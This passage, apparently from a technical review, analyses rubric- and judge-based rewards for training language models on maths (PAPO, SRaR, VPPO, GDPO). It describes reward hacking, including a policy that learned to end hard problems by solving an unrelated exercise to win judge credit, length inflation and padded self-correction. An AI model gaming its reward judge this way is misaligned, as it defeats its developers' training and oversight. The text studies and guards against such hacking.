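The check should measure false passes and false fails separately for solutions with right and wrong answers. A single figure such as the Rubric Reward Model's F1 of 0.693 doesn't show how many of the errors are false passes. The sample also has to contain enough unsound solutions. If the judge passes 10 out of 100 unsound solutions, its true false-pass rate could be roughly 5% to 18%. If 18% of solutions with right answers have unsound reasoning, finding 100 unsound ones requires labeling about 560 solutions with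 right answers.

The next step is to pair sound and unsound solutions of similar length to the same problem and check that the judge scores the sound one higher. If the lengths aren't matched, a judge that just gives longer solutions higher scores might look accurate. Another useful check is to pad some unsound solutions with text that adds no argument, which shouldn't raise their scores. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one.

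Scoring each solution several times measures the judge's random variation, which GRPO's normalization can magnify. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a rubric averages out this variation. If each criterion's score has independent noise with variance τ², the weighted average has variance τ²/M, where M = (Σw)²/Σw² and the w are the weights. For the earlier product rubric, with weights of 6, 2, 1 and 1, M is 100/42, or about 2.4, so its four criteria reduce noise only as much as 2.4 equally weighted ones would. Neither averaging nor rescoring removes an error that the judge makes every time, such as accepting symmetry as a proof. Shan and Shao note that a rubric's wording and output format can change the scores, so the test should use the exact training prompt.

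Teams should keep a second judge out of training, ideally a stronger one from a different model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has both the training judge and the second judge grade the current policy every 20 steps on prompts unlike those in training. It tracks the second judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. To test whether such monitoring would catch a problem in time, a team can give a judge a known bias, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

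The second judge may make the same mistakes as the first, so people still need to label new solutions as the policy changes. Labeling a random sample of recent passes gives an unbiased estimate of the share that are false. Cases where the judges disagree are better for finding new kinds of error, but adding them to the sample would bias the estimate. If the share of false passes rises clearly above its starting level, pausing to repair the judge or the rubric is better than continuing to train.

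### Giving the judge a reference solution

A judge given a reference solution doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Reference solutions also help human experts. Zheng and colleagues gave them to their annotators because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach. The policy must not see the reference solution, which Bhattarai and colleagues compare to an examiner's answer key.

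The judge may grade a proof's similarity to the reference instead of its soundness. For the earlier product problem, in which x + y = 10, the reference might use the identity 4xy = 100 − (x − y)². A policy could instead write the numbers as 5 + d and 5 − d and note that their product is 25 − d². Both proofs are complete, but a judge that grades by similarity may mark the second one down. GRPO's normalization can turn even a half-mark deduction into a large negative advantage, so training would discourage a valid method.

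Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *Open Rubric System* to rubrics that describe an ideal answer. They consider such rubrics reasonable in fields with strong shared norms but harder to extend to open-ended tasks. Mathematics has shared norms for what counts as a proof, but not for which proof to write. The criteria should therefore state what a solution must establish, and the judge's prompt should present the reference solution as one valid method among several.

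The human labels can show whether that works. Labellers can note whether each sound solution uses the reference's method, and the team can compare false-fail rates for the two groups. If the judge fails 5% of sound solutions that follow the reference but 30% of those that don't, the average may look acceptable because most solutions follow the reference. In that case, adding references that use other methods, or giving the judge only the reference's final answer, may be worth some loss of accuracy.

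## Adding a rubric score for the whole solution to the answer reward

Every judge makes some mistakes, and the harm they do depends on how its scores enter the update. Tan and colleagues tested several ways of combining a rubric score with an answer check, in runs of about 1,000 steps. Their method, Process-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), computes a separate advantage from each reward and adds the two. With PAPO, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench and was still improving when training ended. With the outcome reward alone, its score peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%. This is good evidence that a rubric score can keep a run improving after the outcome reward has stopped helping, but the reason is less clear than Tan and colleagues suggest.

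### How the rubric-only run failed

When the rubric score was the only reward, the policy improved for about 300 steps. Because the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave higher scores to longer solutions, responses then lengthened until about step 600, while accuracy stalled and began to fall. Over the next 100 steps, accuracy dropped to 2.4%.

To see what the policy had learned, Tan and colleagues gave the step-1,000 checkpoint five problems and sampled three responses to each. One problem asked for every positive integer n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1. All three responses began sensibly and worked on the problem for 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved it neatly and gave its answer, 2. The correct answer is 1, which the outcome-trained model found all three times.

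On easier problems, the collapsed model did about as well as the others. It seems to have learned to try the problem and, if stuck, to end with a clean solution to a different problem. Five problems are too few to show how often this happened, but three identical endings are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The rubric's lowest grade already applies to any solution that doesn't address the problem, so the fault was in how the judge applied the rubric. One possible cause is the judge's context limit of 8,192 tokens, which had to hold the problem, the reference solution, the response and the judge's analysis. A response of 6,500 tokens, the typical length late in the rubric-only run, left fewer than 1,700 for everything else. The policy could write up to 8,192 tokens, so the longest responses could not fit alongside the problem and reference solution. A team can avoid this risk by giving the judge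 a context limit well above the policy's maximum response length.

### Comparison with a shorter rubric-only run

The rubric-only run by Mang and colleagues did not collapse, but it lasted only 200 steps. Its step count isn't directly comparable with that of the run by Tan and colleagues, because the two runs used different numbers of solutions per step. Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 solutions per step, or about 614,000 by step 600. Mang and colleagues used a batch size of 512 with eight rollouts per problem, which gives about 819,000 solutions over 200 steps if the batch size counts problems, or about 102,000 if it counts solutions.

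Even at the higher figure, their policy probably moved much less. The learning rate was half as large and the run had a third as many steps, so the policy could move roughly a sixth as far, assuming the same number of updates per step. Solutions were also limited to 4,096 tokens, half the limit in the run that collapsed, which left less room to gain reward by writing more.

The problem-specific criteria and the specially trained judge may well be harder to exploit than a general three-level scale, but the run was too short to show whether they would have prevented a collapse.

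### Multiplying the rewards

The simplest way to protect against a judge that passes wrong answers is to multiply the two rewards:

r = r_out × r_proc

r_out is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r_proc is the rubric score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A solution with a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its rubric score, so solving an unrelated exercise no longer earns a reward. Only solutions with right answers need rubric grading, which also saves compute.

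A weighted sum gives less protection against rewarding a wrong solution more than a right one. Mang and colleagues tried weights of 0.75 for the rubric score and 0.25 for the outcome reward, so a wrong solution that the judge scores as perfect earns 0.75, while a right one that it scores 0 earns 0.25.

Multiplication prevented the collapse, and responses grew only to about 1,700 tokens. But accuracy closely followed the outcome-only run and peaked at 46.7%, 0.4 points higher, so the judge added computation to training for almost no benefit.

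### How PAPO combines the advantages

PAPO computes an outcome advantage, A_out, by applying GRPO's usual formula to the outcome rewards of all rollouts for a problem. For the process advantage, A_proc, it normalizes the rubric scores only over C, the set of correct rollouts:

A_proc = (r_proc − mean_C(r_proc)) / std_C(r_proc)

The process advantage A_proc is 0 for every wrong rollout. It is also 0 for the whole group if fewer than two rollouts are correct or if all the correct ones have the same score. The total advantage is

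A = A_out + A_proc

For example, a group of eight solutions might contain five correct ones, of which the judge scores three 1 and two 0.5. The outcome rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so the outcome advantage is +0.77 for each correct solution and −1.29 for each wrong one. Among the five correct solutions, the rubric scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.245. The process advantage is therefore (1 − 0.8)/0.245 = +0.82 for the fully sound solutions and (0.5 − 0.8)/0.245 = −1.22 for the flawed ones.

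The table compares the total advantages under four methods. "Full normalization" is a variant of PAPO that Tan and colleagues tested. It normalizes the rubric scores over all eight rollouts and counts wrong answers as 0.

| Method | Sound and correct | Flawed but correct | Wrong | Peak on OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 46.3% |
| Multiplication | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 | 46.7% |
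| Full normalization | +1.93 | +0.77 | −2.45 | 49.6% |
| PAPO | +1.59 | −0.45 | −1.29 | 51.3% |

PAPO's process advantages always sum to zero over the correct solutions, so the average advantage of the correct solutions in this group is still +0.77, the same as with the outcome reward alone. The judge can only move credit from one correct solution to another. It can't raise the advantage of a wrong answer or lower the average advantage of the correct ones. This rules out the failure in the rubric-only run, where the policy earned high scores for wrong answers. The policy could still learn to write correct solutions in whatever style the judge scores highly.

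### Earlier work on separate normalization

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed normalizing each reward separately when training with several rewards. In one example, two rollouts are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If one rollout earns both rewards and the other earns neither, adding the rewards and then normalizing gives the same advantages as if the better rollout had earned only one. Normalizing each reward before adding makes the advantages twice as large when the better rollout earns both rewards as when it earns only one.

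Their method, GDPO, also rescales the summed advantages over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this rescaling, training occasionally failed to converge. PAPO's formula doesn't include it.

In experiments on tool use, with five runs per method, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for a 3-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The correctness reward began to decline after about 400 training steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. Programs computed all these rewards, so the results support separate normalization but don't show how it works with a judge that makes mistakes. Xie and colleagues, who score individual steps, found only a small gain from separate normalization.

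Liu and colleagues also studied what happens when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. The policy learned to keep its responses short within about 100 steps, but correctness fell. Halving the weight of the length reward made little difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of responses over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, so some of the gain may have come from longer reasoning.

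A rubric score that the policy can raise by writing more is likely to cause the same problem, which is a reason to restrict the score to correct answers instead of relying on a small weight. With a rubric score restricted this way, GDPO's formula is the same as full normalization in the table, apart from the final rescaling. PAPO's addition is to normalize the scores only over correct solutions.

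### Why PAPO did better than multiplication

Tan and colleagues attribute PAPO's success largely to reduced signal exhaustion. Late in training, about 44% of rollouts had zero advantage under PAPO, compared with 69% in the outcome-only run, so roughly 80% more rollouts contributed to each update. They argue that multiplication doesn't solve the problem because all-correct groups with similar rubric scores still get advantages close to zero.

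The formulas contradict that argument. When every answer in a group is right, the multiplied reward equals the rubric score. PAPO's outcome advantage is then zero, and its process advantage normalizes the same scores over the same rollouts, so the two methods produce identical advantages. These advantages are zero if all the scores are equal, but they can be large even when the scores are similar, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences.

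Multiplication therefore restores as much signal in an all-correct group as PAPO does, but it gained only 0.4 points. Signal exhaustion may explain why the outcome-only run stalled, but it can't explain the 4.6-point gap between PAPO and multiplication. A lower share of zero advantages is also weak evidence, because a judge that graded at random would lower it too.

The explanation must lie in mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that in these groups, normalizing correctness and quality together lets the difference between right and wrong mask differences in quality. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same mechanism for rewards that are added before normalization, where the reward with the larger variance dominates. In the example group, differences among correct solutions account for 20% of the variance in the multiplied rewards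 and 38% of the variance in PAPO's advantages.

This can't be the whole explanation. Differences in quality account for only 5% of the variance under full normalization, less than under multiplication, yet accuracy was 2.9 points higher. The size of the updates doesn't explain the ranking either. In this group, the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 under multiplication, 1.27 under PAPO and 1.95 under full normalization, but PAPO, with the middle value, did best. *Two is better than one* holds the standard deviation at about 1 for both orders of normalization, which would be a useful control here too.

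A better explanation may be that the methods differ in how they treat a right answer that the judge rejects. Suppose three of eight answers are right, with rubric scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplication gives the solution scored 0 an advantage of −0.54, the same as a wrong answer. PAPO gives it +0.07, and full normalization gives it +0.75. If a group contains only one right answer and the judge scores it 0, multiplication makes every reward in the group 0, so there is no update. Under PAPO and full normalization, the answer keeps its advantage of +2.65.

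Right answers to hard problems are rare, so withholding credit for them hurts training, especially if the judge was wrong to reject them. Both methods that beat multiplication keep some of that credit. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A simple first step would be to count how often the judge gives a correct solution a score of 0, and on which problems.

Another result suggests that PAPO's benefit doesn't depend on all-correct groups. Tan and colleagues added PAPO to DAPO, whose dynamic sampling discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 55.0% to 61.1%. If the implementation discarded all-correct groups before using the rubric scores, as the original DAPO would, all of that gain came from mixed groups.

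### Making some correct answers less likely

In the example group, PAPO gives the flawed solutions with correct answers a negative advantage, so the policy becomes less likely to write them. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the lowest advantage among solutions with correct answers was about −1.49. With only an outcome reward, their advantage can't be below zero.

This makes sense if the judge is right about the flaw. PAPO can discourage an invalid trick, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, while increasing the total probability of right answers.

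PAPO also penalizes flawed solutions less when the problem is hard. If only three of eight rollouts are correct, a correct solution that the judge scores 0 can still have a small positive advantage, as in the earlier example. As the policy improves and more of the group is correct, the outcome advantage of each correct answer shrinks, so a low rubric score is more likely to make the total advantage negative.

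The main risk is that PAPO also discourages valid solutions. The rubric's middle grade covers minor errors as well as omitted details, so a strict judge may give 0.5 to a short but complete argument. What this costs depends on the other correct solutions:

| Rubric scores of the five correct solutions | Advantage of a solution scored 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | +0.77 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.45 |
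| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | −1.23 |

In the last case, a correct solution that misses one detail gets an advantage almost as low as a wrong answer's −1.29. PAPO can give a correct solution a lower advantage than a wrong one only in groups of nine or more rollouts. For example, if ten of sixteen rollouts are correct, and nine of those score 1 while the tenth scores 0.5, the tenth gets −2.23 and the wrong answers get −1.29. Training then discourages a correct solution with a small omission more strongly than a wrong answer.

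Anyone who uses PAPO with larger groups should therefore check the range of its advantages. Multiplying A_proc by a weight below about 0.69 would keep the tenth solution above the wrong answers in that example. In the group of eight with two flawed solutions, a weight of 0.63 would bring their advantage to zero. In an all-correct group whose scores differ, any positive weight makes some advantages negative because they must sum to zero, so PAPO can only get a signal from such a group by discouraging some of its correct solutions.

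Another option is to stop dividing the rubric score by its standard deviation, so that a small difference in score has a small effect. In the first example, the flawed solutions would then get 0.77 − 0.30 = +0.47. But when Liu and colleagues removed the division from GRPO in their tool-use experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the required format.

### Results for other models

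Tan and colleagues compared PAPO with outcome-only training on four Qwen models. They averaged scores across six benchmarks: OlympiadBench, MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

| Model | OlympiadBench, outcome only | OlympiadBench, PAPO | Average, outcome only | Average, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 35.7% |
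| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3% | 51.3% | 41.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3% | 59.8% | 47.1% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with DAPO | 55.0% | 61.1% | 47.8% | 53.0% |

PAPO did better in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The exceptions were the 3-billion-parameter model's results on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. HumanEval scores rose for all four models even though they trained only on mathematics, so the benefit may extend beyond the kind of problem the judge graded.

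Some of the individual gains are uncertain because they come from small tests. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10.8% to 15.8%, but the test has 30 problems with four attempts each, so the model went from 13 correct attempts to 19. OlympiadBench has 674 problems, so its results are much more reliable.

The average gain in mathematics grew with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 2.1 points to 3.6 and then 4.9. Tan and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more. That is plausible, because a stronger model produces more groups with several correct solutions to compare, but three sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

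PAPO's results also vary between runs. In the runs matched to control experiments with random and length-based scores, it peaked at 50.0% on OlympiadBench instead of 51.3%. The lower peak is only 0.4 points above the result for full normalization. Restricting normalization to correct solutions may therefore matter less than it appears to in the ablation, while the advantage over multiplication is less likely to be noise.

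### Other reasons for the gain

More problems, or harder ones, might have delayed the outcome-only run's decline without a judge. Tan and colleagues trained on 20,000 problems from a pool of about 131,000. At 128 problems per step, the policy had trained on each one about seven times by step 1,090. A reference model had also solved a fifth of the problems in all eight attempts, which makes uniform groups likely from the start. The gain over DAPO is more convincing on this point, because DAPO's dynamic sampling already filters out uniform groups.

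Data or a judge would each have helped some groups more than others. The average training reward levelled off at about 55–62% under both PAPO and the outcome reward. With that average, and with 69% of rollouts in uniform groups late in the outcome-only run, more than a tenth of all groups must have been all wrong. PAPO does not help those groups because it grades only correct solutions.

The similar training rewards also show that PAPO didn't solve many more of its training problems. Its advantage appeared on held-out problems, as one would expect if it had learned sounder methods. But its responses were much longer, at about 4,600 tokens late in training compared with at most about 1,700 under multiplication. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy by itself, so it would help to compare the trained models under the same limit on response length.

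The PAPO-trained model checked its answers more often than the model trained only on outcomes. On OlympiadBench problems that both models solved, 47.7% of the PAPO-trained model's responses included an explicit check, compared with 22.7% for the outcome-only model. For example, both models solved log₂(log₂(2x − 2)) = 2 and found x = 9, but only the PAPO-trained model substituted 9 back into the equation.

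Checking is a good habit, and the earlier equation √(x + 6) = x requires it because squaring introduces a false solution. For the logarithm equation, though, every step is reversible, so the check adds nothing to the proof. A judge that always scores solutions higher for including a check would reward unnecessary text in such cases. The higher rate of checking may therefore reflect more careful reasoning, or only a style that the judge scores highly.

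The human check of the judge is also narrow. Three people graded 500 responses to MATH-500 problems without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which model had written them, and the judge's agreement with their majority grade was 91.2%. That figure covers only one combination of model and benchmark, and Tan and colleagues warn against treating it as general validation. MATH-500 is easier than the competition problems on which PAPO made its largest gains, and flawed reasoning behind right answers is more common on harder problems.

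The first version of the paper acknowledged that every policy came from the Qwen family and that GPT-OSS-20B was the only judge. The revised version added SmolLM3-3B, from another family, and GPT-OSS-120B as a larger judge. A team with a different model or judge should still run its own comparison. The comparison should include multiplication, which is simpler than PAPO and uses the same judge scores, and should continue well past the point where the outcome-only run peaks.

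## Scoring individual reasoning steps against a rubric

PAPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so one bad step can lower the advantage of several good ones. In Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), by Xie and colleagues, the judge instead links each criterion to a single step, and the resulting score affects only that step's tokens.

By their earlier count, an outcome reward would reinforce the 18.2% of steps that were wrong in solutions with right answers, and penalize the 49.9% that were correct in solutions with wrong answers. The second figure probably overstates the useful work in wrong solutions. The judge assessed each step as if all the earlier ones were correct, so a step that followed validly from a mistake counted as correct. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counted only the steps before the first mistake. Of 3,000 wrong solutions from a 4-billion-parameter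 model, 88% had at least one such step. On average, these steps made up 34% of the solution, so an outcome reward would still penalize a lot of sound work.

### How SRaR scores a step

The policy marks its steps with numbered headings, and a small format reward reinforces this. The rubric contains three kinds of criteria. "Suggest" criteria describe steps that a standard solution needs, "pitfall" criteria describe known errors, and "bonus" criteria describe optional insights, such as a much shorter derivation.

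To write a rubric, GPT-5 solves the problem several times. A check of the final answers separates the right solutions from the wrong ones, and GPT-5 then compares the two groups and lists the differences. The dataset covers 16,560 problems. On average, each rubric has 4.6 "suggest" criteria, 1.3 pitfalls and 0.7 bonuses, plus a check of the final answer.

One problem gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 and asks for xy + 1/(xy). The "suggest" criteria are to multiply the two equations, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtract 2 from 12 to get 10. The pitfall is leaving out the 2 in the expansion, and the bonus is for finding the answer without solving for x or y.

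Comparing solutions in this way gives the rubric writer real errors to work from, which Gunjal and colleagues' rubric writer lacked. But the errors are GPT-5's, and a small policy may make different ones. In a sample of 100 solutions from training, wrong solutions triggered 24.2% of the pitfalls and correct ones triggered 2.5%, so the pitfalls catch some of the policy's mistakes.

The suggest criteria can be too closely tied to one method. In the example, the two equations can be rearranged as xy + 1 = 3y and xy + 1 = 4x, so 3y = 4x. A solver can use this to find x and y and then reach 10 by valid algebra, but that solution meets none of the three suggest criteria as written.

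For each criterion, the judge reports whether the solution satisfies it and which step it concerns. The scores are:

- **Suggest criterion met:** +0.8 divided by the number of suggest criteria
- **Pitfall triggered:** −1.0 divided by the number of pitfalls
- **Bonus earned:** +1.0 divided by the number of bonus criteria

Adding up the scores linked to step k of rollout i gives its raw score, d_{k,i}. SRaR then normalizes this score against the same-numbered step in the other rollouts and adds the outcome advantage:

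A_{i,k} = A_out,i + (d_{k,i} − μ_k) / σ_k

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores for step k, taken over the rollouts in which the judge linked at least one criterion to that step. If there is only one such rollout, the rubric part is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes three two-step solutions to this problem. Rollout A is correct. Rollout B leaves out the 2 in step 1 and answers 12. Rollout C expands correctly but adds 2 instead of subtracting it in step 2, and answers 14. If we ignore the bonus, each "suggest" criterion is worth 0.27 and the pitfall is worth −1.0.

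| Rollout | Outcome advantage | Raw score, step 1 | Raw score, step 2 | Total advantage, step 1 | Total advantage, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +1.41 | 0.53 | 0.27 | +2.12 | +2.83 |
| B (wrong) | −0.71 | −0.73 | 0 | −2.12 | −1.41 |
| C (wrong) | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

An outcome reward alone would have given rollout C's correct first step an advantage of −0.71, but the rubric score cancels that penalty. Rollout B's second step follows validly from the flawed expansion, but it loses credit because its conclusion isn't 10.

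The size of the pitfall penalty makes no difference here. If the judge had only withheld credit for the expansion, rollout B's first step would have scored 0.27 instead of −0.73, and normalization would have produced the same advantages. The point values matter only when the rollouts have at least three different scores for a step.

Omissions are harder to penalize because a missing step has no tokens to penalize. In the earlier product problem, the flawed solution never proves the upper bound. A judge might link that omission to the sentence about symmetry, or it might not link it to any step, in which case the omission may go unpenalized.

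### Accuracy, looping and sound reasoning

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B for 200 steps in their non-thinking mode, which skips the long reasoning phase before the answer. They used DAPO's settings, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The most informative baseline is Rubrics as Rewards, which turned the same rubrics and judge into one score for the whole response. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

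| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40% | 54.63% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 58.54% | 61.65% |
| DAPO, outcome reward | 67.26% | 72.31% |
| Rubrics as Rewards | 68.96% | 73.06% |
| SRaR | 72.53% | 75.81% |

SRaR beat whole-response scoring by 3.6 points on the smaller model and 2.8 on the larger one. These gains are useful, but each figure is a single result with no estimate of variation between runs. In code generation, SRaR led DAPO by less than two points on three benchmarks and trailed slightly on the fourth.

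Xie and colleagues argue that step scores help most when solutions are long. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain on each benchmark correlated with the average number of steps (r = 0.91). The larger model's results don't fit this pattern. It gained 0.8 points on AIME 2025, where solutions averaged 3.6 steps, but 6.6 points on Minerva Math, where they averaged 1.6. The results within OlympiadBench support the argument better. SRaR's lead there was 0.7 points on the problems where the untrained model wrote the shortest responses and 13.4 points on those where it wrote the longest.

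SRaR also reduced looping, in which a model keeps revising or repeating its work without settling on an answer. Of 960 solutions to AIME 2025 problems, 26.5% looped after training with SRaR and 48.1% after training with whole-response scoring. Xie and colleagues attribute the higher rate to reward hacking, because a judge may give credit for visible checking and self-correction.

The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. The untrained model looped in 56.8% of its solutions, more than either trained model, and there is no comparable figure for training with an outcome reward alone. The type of looping did change, with self-correction phrases rising from 0.9 per solution in the untrained model to 25.4 after whole-response scoring and 14.8 after SRaR, but outcome-only training might also have raised their number.

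When solutions didn't loop, the two rubric-trained models were about equally accurate, at 52.8% for SRaR and 53.4% for whole-response scoring. SRaR's advantage on this test came from looping less often and from being right more often when it did loop. But a model can loop because it is stuck on a hard problem, so preventing loops wouldn't necessarily produce more right answers.

The evidence for sounder reasoning is weaker. With one solution per AIME 2025 problem, SRaR produced a right answer with entirely correct steps in 14 of 30 cases (46.7%). Whole-response scoring did so in 10 of 29 (34.5%), excluding one response with no readable reasoning. The 12-point difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

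Xie and colleagues also point out that none of SRaR's 14 solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, compared with two of the baseline's 12. If two flawed solutions were placed at random among these 26, both would be the baseline's about 20% of the time. Checking all 960 solutions from the looping test would give a much better estimate of the difference.

### What the ablations show

Normalizing the step scores across rollouts mattered far more than any other part of the design. Without it, average accuracy fell to 56.76%, not much better than the untrained model's, and the policy put all its reasoning into a single step.

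Most raw scores are positive, and scores within a step add up. A solution that meets four criteria, each worth 0.2, in four separate steps gets +0.2 on every token, but one that meets all four under a single heading gets +0.8. The raw scores therefore rewarded removing the headings. The ablation removed both mean subtraction and division by the standard deviation, so it doesn't show whether both are necessary.

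Separating the outcome and rubric advantages made little difference. When Xie and colleagues merged the two rewards before normalization, accuracy was 72.06%, half a point lower than with the full method.

The paper also lists an accuracy of 67.85% for removing the step format, but that run used outcome-only DAPO without the headings, so it removed the rubric rewards too. DAPO with headings scored 67.26%, which shows that requiring them lowers accuracy only slightly. This comparison doesn't measure how much SRaR depends on the headings.

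Using only suggest criteria gave 71.39%, using only pitfalls gave 71.97%, and using only bonuses gave 70.89%. The bonus result is surprising because correct solutions met only 12.5% of the bonus criteria and incorrect solutions met none. Either the exact content of the rubric matters less than expected, or results vary too much between runs to compare the three.

The judge agreed with human annotators about whether the solution satisfied the criterion in 89.3% of 664 cases. When both named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. If verdict errors and step errors are independent, about 28% of the judge's reports contain at least one. Repeated judgements of the same solution almost always agreed, so asking the judge again would not correct most of these errors.

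Accuracy was still 71.00% with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 70.86% with a 30-billion-parameter judge from the same family. The small judge's result is encouraging, but 200 training steps give the policy little time to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

### Matching steps between solutions

SRaR compares steps by number, but step 2 of one solution may not serve the same purpose as step 2 of another. One solution might restate the problem in step 1 and expand the product in step 2, while another expands the product in step 1 and concludes in step 2. The algorithm would then compare the first solution's expansion with the second's conclusion.

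This can produce large advantages even when solutions are equally good. Suppose eight solutions all meet four criteria worth 0.2 each. Seven meet one criterion in each of four steps, while the eighth meets all four in a single step. That step scores 0.8, against 0.2 for the other solutions' first steps, so all of the eighth solution's tokens get a rubric advantage of +2.65. The other seven get −0.38 on their first steps and zero on the rest.

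Xie and colleagues expect that packing several operations into one step would make the feedback coarser without inflating the reward. In this example, it inflates the reward despite the normalization. The full method avoided the single-step collapse during its 200 training steps, so the incentive may be weak in practice, but the number of reasoning steps is worth tracking in a longer run.

*ExpRL* (2026) avoids the matching problem by comparing scores within a single solution. Its judge scores successively longer openings of the solution, and each segment gets credit for the change in score since the previous opening. A segment that raises the score gets a positive advantage wherever it appears. Because the score measures how well the work so far aligns with a reference solution, a valid method that differs from the reference could still lose credit.

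### Rubric credit for wrong answers

PAPO gives rubric credit only to solutions with right answers, while SRaR gives it to all solutions. SRaR can therefore protect correct steps in a failed solution, but the policy can also earn reward without solving the problem.

Separate normalization stops rubric scores from changing the outcome advantage, but SRaR then adds the rubric and outcome advantages together, so a higher rubric score still raises the total. Xie and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that separate normalization prevents a rollout from gaming the rubric to raise its overall advantage.

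In a group of eight with five right answers, for example, each wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −1.29. A step in one of these answers can have a rubric advantage as high as +2.65, which brings its total to +1.36. When every answer is wrong, the outcome advantage is zero and the rubric alone determines the update. Xie and colleagues also prove that the two parts have the same mean square whenever scores vary, so the rubric part is comparable in size to the outcome part.

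*Mosaic* (2026), which trains agents over several sessions, uses two rules to limit a similar local signal. The first removes positive signals from unsuccessful sessions when the whole group has failed. This rule must apply after normalization, because subtracting the mean can make a bad score positive. For example, if three wrong solutions have step scores of −1, −1 and −0.5, normalization gives the third +1.41, even though it may also contain a known error.

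The second rule removes any correction that would reverse the sign of the outcome advantage. In the worked example, rollout C's first step could still rise from −0.71 to zero, but no higher. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly caps a bonus at a fixed fraction of the outcome advantage's size. This makes the bonus zero whenever the outcome advantage is zero, so it can't help with uniform groups.

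The underlying concern also applies to trained scorers. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) identifies miscalibration as a central problem with PRMs and makes the effect of their scores depend on whether the answer is right.

Under *Mosaic*'s rules, a correct step in a wrong solution can avoid a penalty but is never reinforced. This restriction seems reasonable until a team knows how often its judge passes bad steps in wrong solutions.

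### Protecting the steps before the first error

Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, uses a process reward model (PRM) only to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. The steps before that error form the good prefix, which earns partial credit.

VPPO gives every token in a correct solution a value of 1. In an incorrect solution, tokens in the good prefix get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The algorithm averages these values over each solution, takes the mean of those averages over the group, and subtracts it from every token's value.

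In the worked example, rollout C averages 0.25 if its two steps have the same length. Rollouts A and B average 1 and 0, so the group mean is 0.42. Rollout A gets +0.58, rollout B gets −0.42, and rollout C gets +0.08 for its correct first step and −0.42 for its second.

VPPO also provides a signal when every answer is wrong, because it can still reinforce the good prefixes and discourage the steps that follow. It has no effect when every answer is right, and it never penalizes a wrong step in a solution with a right answer. It therefore addresses the 49.9% problem but not the 18.2% one.

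Liu and colleagues deliberately leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With an outcome reward, this division can't produce an advantage above 2.65 in a group of eight. VPPO has no such limit, because its token values vary within each solution, while its standard deviation only measures how much the solutions' averages differ. Suppose three wrong solutions have good prefixes covering 48%, 50% and 52% of their tokens. Their average token values are 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.008. Dividing by it would turn advantages of about ±0.25 into about ±31. In their tests, all three models were less accurate with the division.

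The PRM's mistakes are less harmful in this design. On wrong solutions from the ProcessBench test, the PRM found the exact first error 63.2% of the time and placed it too early 25.0% of the time. Placing it too early only withholds credit from some correct steps, which outcome-only training would have penalized anyway. In another 4.5% of cases the PRM found no error, and VPPO then gives no prefix credit. Placing the error too late is harmful because it rewards a wrong step, and this happened in 7.3% of cases. The rate was 9.3% on the policy's own solutions, using the verdicts of OpenAI's o1 as the reference.

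Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks improved for all three models:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
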